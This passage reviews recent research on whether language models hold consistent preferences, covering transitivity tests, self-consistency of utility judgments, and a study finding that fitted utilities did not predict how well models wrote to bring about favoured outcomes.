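A coherence argument predicts that more capable systems will have more consistent preferences, and some evidence supports this. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer intransitive preferences, and a single utility function predicted their choices more accurately. The study treats decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But a model that has to pick one of two options may pick decisively even if its preferences are incomplete. To check this, we would need Thornley's test of slightly improving one of the options.

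The study also assumed, when fitting its utility functions, that any remaining inconsistency is random noise around one true ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption. If it were true, a model that chose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The open model gpt-oss-20b violated this condition in moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and sampling error didn't explain the violations.

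Models' numerical judgments are inconsistent too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a person would pay for various items. If she would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, she should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $20. The models' answers didn't fit any single utility function. Because the judgments concerned someone else's preferences, they reveal more about how well models reason about utilities than about the models' own preferences. Cooper and colleagues tested consistency with 567 hand-checked constraints, such as the rule that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A. In August 2026, the best models still fell well short of full consistency, although Fable 5 was already close to a perfect score on decision theory.

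Even consistent answers may have little to do with how a model acts. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then gave each model writing tasks and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. The model ranked that outcome high in half the cases and low in the other half. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

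The models could have written better, since urging them to try harder produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, or perhaps the rankings describe only how they answer questions about outcomes. In either case, the utility function fitted to their choices between outcomes didn't predict how well they wrote to bring about those outcomes.
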